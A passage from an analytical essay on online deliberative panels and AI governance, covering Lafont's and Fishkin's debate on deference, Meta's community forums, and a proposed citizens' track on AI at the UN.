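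Neither experiment shows whether outsiders trust an online panel less than one that meets in person. Himmelroos and colleagues told everyone who read about the jury that it had met online, and the German experiment dealt only with online discussion. The British and Finnish trials varied whether people met online or in person, but their reported ratings came from participants, who know much more about a panel than the public does.

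This gap would be easy to fill. Researchers could reuse the Finnish description but tell half of the respondents that the jury had met in a hotel. With a similar number of answers, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting a quarter-point difference in trust.

### Lafont's objection

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, would say that even complete public trust in online panels would be misplaced. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), she objects to what she calls politically blind deference. You defer blindly if you have no reason to expect that a decision will match the one you would have made yourself, had you thought about it with the relevant information. For example, a voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly.

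Someone who cares more about privacy than convenience can expect a panel chosen by lot to include people who feel the same, but has no reason to expect them to be in the majority. Random selection therefore doesn't give that person a reason to follow the panel's recommendations. The same person could follow a privacy group's advice on encryption, even without understanding encryption, because the group shares their values.

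One possible answer is that citizens can authorise a panel to decide and later withdraw that authority. Lafont replies that people who appoint a dictator they can later remove still do not live in a democracy. She also thinks politics differs from science, where researchers can ignore a view that evidence refuted long ago. Laws force people to obey, so a majority owes reasons even to people it considers badly mistaken. Panel members who persuade one another have not yet given those reasons to anyone else.

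In *Can Democracy be Deliberative and Participatory?*, Lafont (2017) concludes that giving panels decision-making power would make the political system as a whole less legitimate. She would keep panels but use them to inform and provoke debate among the wider public, who could then accept or reject the arguments for themselves.

### Fishkin's reply

Fishkin answers that a panel shows what the whole public would think under good conditions. His example is a 2011 Deliberative Poll on pensions in Japan. Before discussion, 69% of participants supported moving to individual pension funds, about the same as in ordinary polls. Afterwards, only 29% did, because people had realised they would bear the investment risk themselves.

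The government had to act on pensions, which most people had not thought much about. Fishkin argues that the usual alternatives to following the panel are to follow a poll that reflects headlines or to ignore the public. If a jury voted before and after a trial, nobody would want the judge to use the first vote. He also argues that following the panel would not be blind, because outsiders can see the reasons that changed people's minds.

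The Japanese figures partly meet Lafont's definition. Support fell from 69% to 29%, so at least 40 of every 69 initial supporters (58%) must have changed their minds. An outsider who liked individual funds therefore had some reason to think they would have changed their mind too. This reason would be stronger if the organisers also published the results for people with similar values, such as those who don't mind financial risk. A citizens' assembly usually publishes its recommendations and votes, which don't show what people who started with a particular opinion thought by the end.

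Fishkin and Lafont are partly answering different questions. Fishkin asks which evidence of public opinion a government should use, while Lafont asks what would entitle a government to expect obedience. A government can treat a panel as good evidence without asking anyone to defer to it, as long as the government makes the decision itself and defends it in public. Fishkin's argument is therefore enough for advisory panels, which include all the panels on AI described so far. Lafont's argument becomes much stronger if someone proposes to let a panel make the decision.

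The objection also applies differently to companies. Users never had a vote on how Meta's chatbot behaves, so a panel that advises Meta takes no power away from them. But if Meta told legislators that a law was unnecessary because its panel had already settled the matter, it would be asking everyone else to defer to a few hundred people.

Fishkin's more ambitious answer is that everyone should deliberate, so that nobody has to defer to a discussion they missed. He and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a national holiday called Deliberation Day, when the government would pay citizens to discuss the issues before an election. Professional facilitators in the United States charge $1,500 a day, so the facilitators alone would cost $15 billion if 100 million people met in groups of ten. Fishkin hopes that online meetings with software facilitation will make the idea affordable. He accepts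 that a mass event would not have a representative sample, so its results would not show what the whole public would think unless nearly everyone came.

### Which parts of the reply depend on meeting online

Meeting online affects some parts of Fishkin's reply much more than others.

| What the reply requires | Effect of meeting online |
|---|---|
| The panel resembles the public | Potentially large, because different people may accept the invitation or drop out |
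| Participants receive balanced information | Small, because the same briefing and experts can reach people in either mode |
| Participants consider one another's reasons | Uncertain, since Finnish participants rated in-person discussions higher but opinions moved in the same direction |
| Outsiders can find out what the reasons were | Probably helpful, because the platform keeps transcripts |

A poor sample would be the most damaging problem. If the participants differ from the public in ways that affect their opinions, the panel shows only what people like them would think, however good the discussions are.

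AI that summarises or rewrites contributions creates a different difficulty. Fishkin's answer to the charge of blind deference depends on outsiders being able to see participants' reasons. If a model's summary leaves out a minority's argument, outsiders see the model's account instead of the participants' own reasons. The result of a private questionnaire would still stand, but the explanation for it would be less reliable. Organisers can reduce this problem by publishing anonymised transcripts with the summary, so journalists and critics can check it.

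Users of the Habermas Machine never talk to one another, so their final opinions are not evidence of what people would think after hearing from their fellow citizens. They are evidence of what people would think after an exchange with a well-informed mediator, which may still be useful to know.

### Who sets the agenda for a company's panel

Democracy Technologies describes Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots as the first Deliberative Poll that a private company initiated to gather opinions relevant to its products. Outsiders might worry less about Meta's role if an independent body had controlled the process, but published accounts differ on who did what. Democracy Technologies credits Stanford with running the forum. The Behavioural Insights Team says it designed and delivered the forum with Stanford, and describes an ongoing partnership with Meta. Chang and colleagues say the Stanford lab directed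 the design. All three accounts could be accurate, but they leave it unclear who made the final decisions about the questions.

Meta says it considers a topic suitable if it is significant, difficult and broad. A broad topic has several possible solutions that affect a whole area of governance and not just one product. Choosing broad topics makes sense if the aim is to get general guidance from a weekend's discussion, but it also makes a panel unlikely ever to discuss whether Meta should withdraw a particular product.

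The wording of the questions can narrow the discussion further. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, participants in 2024 considered how AI agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences". Someone who didn't want an agent to be proactive at all would have had to challenge the question before answering it. The 2025 forum on agents had a similar slant.

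A company could deal with much of this by giving up control of the agenda. It could pay into a fund and let an independent board choose the topic, questions and experts. An even simpler step would be to include the option of not offering the feature in every list of proposals.

### What Meta changed

Meta promises to report periodically on how each forum has affected its decisions. Its page on the forums, updated in March 2026, lists one change, the introduction of mute assist, which automatically detects speech in public virtual worlds. Meta says the 2022 forum on bullying in the metaverse "played a direct role" in that change. This is consistent with the forum's discussions, which covered whether software should listen for abusive speech. It is hard to tell whether Meta would have added the tool anyway.

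The same page names no change that followed from the forums on AI, although the first took place 29 months earlier. Meta explains that the forums often deal with long-term questions, so the results may gradually influence many decisions. That may be true, but outsiders can't check an influence that Meta doesn't identify. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024), released with the 2023 results, said that the forum was meant to complement advice from experts and academics. Meta therefore didn't promise to follow the results, and participants had no grounds to expect it to.

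Participants in 2023 took clear positions on some points, such as opposing chatbots' secret use of past conversations. For each such finding, Meta could say what it had changed or why it had changed nothing. The OECD already expects this of public authorities in its model. A commitment made before the panel met would be more convincing, because Meta could not wait to see whether it liked the answers. The most persuasive evidence of influence would be Meta dropping an announced plan because a panel disagreed with it.

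### Does taking part make people trust the sponsor?

A company may also hope that consulting people will improve its reputation. In *Rebuilding Trust?*, Kim, Dale and Tsoir set out to measure whether the 2023 forum changed participants' trust in other people and in Meta, compared with the controls. The abstract gives no results and describes earlier findings on deliberation and trust as mixed.

A rise in participants' trust in Meta would be weak evidence that the forum was legitimate. The forum had about 1,500 participants, but its result matters to everyone who uses Meta's products. Participants might also trust Meta more because they enjoyed the event and were treated well, even if Meta later ignored them. A fall in trust would not show that the forum was unfair, because a balanced briefing on chatbots and privacy could give people good reasons to trust Meta less.

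A more revealing study would randomly tell half the participants what the company had done with their advice, then survey all of them again a year later. If trust rose only among people who heard about a real change, the company's actions would explain the increase. If it rose just as much among the others, the company would have gained trust without having to change anything.

### When a public body commissions the panel

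Public bodies have also commissioned online panels on technical subjects. Taiwan's 2024 Deliberative Poll on AI is the natural comparison with Meta's forums, because it used the same Stanford platform. Its wording presented AI as a remedy for false information, so public commissioning doesn't guarantee a neutral question. The advantage of public commissioning is that a government can afterwards make rules for every company, and voters can remove it if they dislike how it treats a panel's advice. Meta's users can only complain or leave if they dislike what the company does.

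The Finnish climate jury shows that an online panel can influence public policy. The environment ministry asked it to comment on 14 proposed measures, and the jury criticised some. Himmelroos and colleagues report that several of its arguments appeared in the final climate plan. The jury had more influence than Meta has documented for its forums on AI, although it had only 33 members.

However, the ministry could choose which arguments to use. Critics of advisory panels call this cherry-picking, because a government can adopt the proposals it already liked and cite the panel in support. Making a panel's decisions binding would prevent this, but Lafont's objection would apply again. Requiring the government to reply in writing to every recommendation is a reasonable compromise. The government still makes the decision and is responsible for it, and the public can judge both the panel's reasons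 for a proposal and the government's reasons for rejecting it.

### A citizens' track for international AI governance

No single government can make rules for AI everywhere, so campaigners want citizens to have a formal role in international talks. They published a white paper on 6 July 2026, to coincide with the opening of the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026), the proposed citizens' track would have three parts: public engagement organised within global institutions, local assemblies in many countries, and "docking points" to connect them.

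The Citizens' Track on AI white paper asks leaders to commit to creating docking points, which are places in the official process where leaders would hear and consider assemblies' conclusions. Connected by Data, the campaign's interim secretariat, went further in its submission to the UN, *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). It asked the UN to invite assemblies around the world to report to the 2027 Global Dialogue, and to include the public in reviewing whether governments keep their commitments. The second request matters more for influence, because a government can listen to an assembly's report and then forget about it.

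The proposal has a precedent in the first global citizens' track, which was launched at the UN climate summit COP30, according to Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* (2026). The version for AI has no official role so far, but its supporters have presented it at side events, and it has received seed funding from the Swiss foreign ministry, among others. Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reports that the environment minister, Albert Rösti, said AI governance must put people at its centre. This is encouraging, but a multi-stakeholder process can include companies, researchers and campaign groups without including randomly chosen citizens.

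The campaigners have also collected over 80 examples of public participation in AI from the past five years, with more than 200,000 participants from over 95 countries. These examples show that people in many places are willing to take part. But they average about 2,500 participants each, so some must have been far larger than an ordinary citizens' assembly, and their results may not all deserve the same weight. The white paper's claim that participation "builds deep public legitimacy" is stronger than the Finnish experiment supports, since reading a real jury's recommendation raised trust by only about a third of a point out of ten.

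Local assemblies would avoid some of the problems of a single global panel. Members could meet in person, in their own language, without a visa or a fast connection. But someone would have to combine hundreds of reports into a summary that diplomats would read. An AI model doing this might leave out a concern that mattered greatly in a few places. The campaign could let each assembly check how the summary presents its conclusions, and attach a dissent if it disagrees.

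Landemore and Tang want their independent citizens' assembly to play a different role, as a witness that all sides of the AI race find credible. They argue that AI companies and governments would each prefer a slower race if they could trust their rivals to slow down too. That trust would require both a credible witness and a way to verify what everyone is doing. Evaluators with access to the companies' systems could help with verification, but a rival government has little reason to believe evaluators hired by an American company.

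Acceptance would matter more for this assembly than for any of the panels so far, because a witness is useless if one side doesn't believe it. Independence would help, but members would still depend on experts to tell them what is happening inside a data centre, and each government would want to know who chose those experts. Meeting online would let the assembly include people from far more countries for the same money, but it would also have to convince the American and Chinese governments that nobody had tampered with the platform, fed answers to members or impersonated them. Flying everyone to Geneva might be worth the cost for this assembly.
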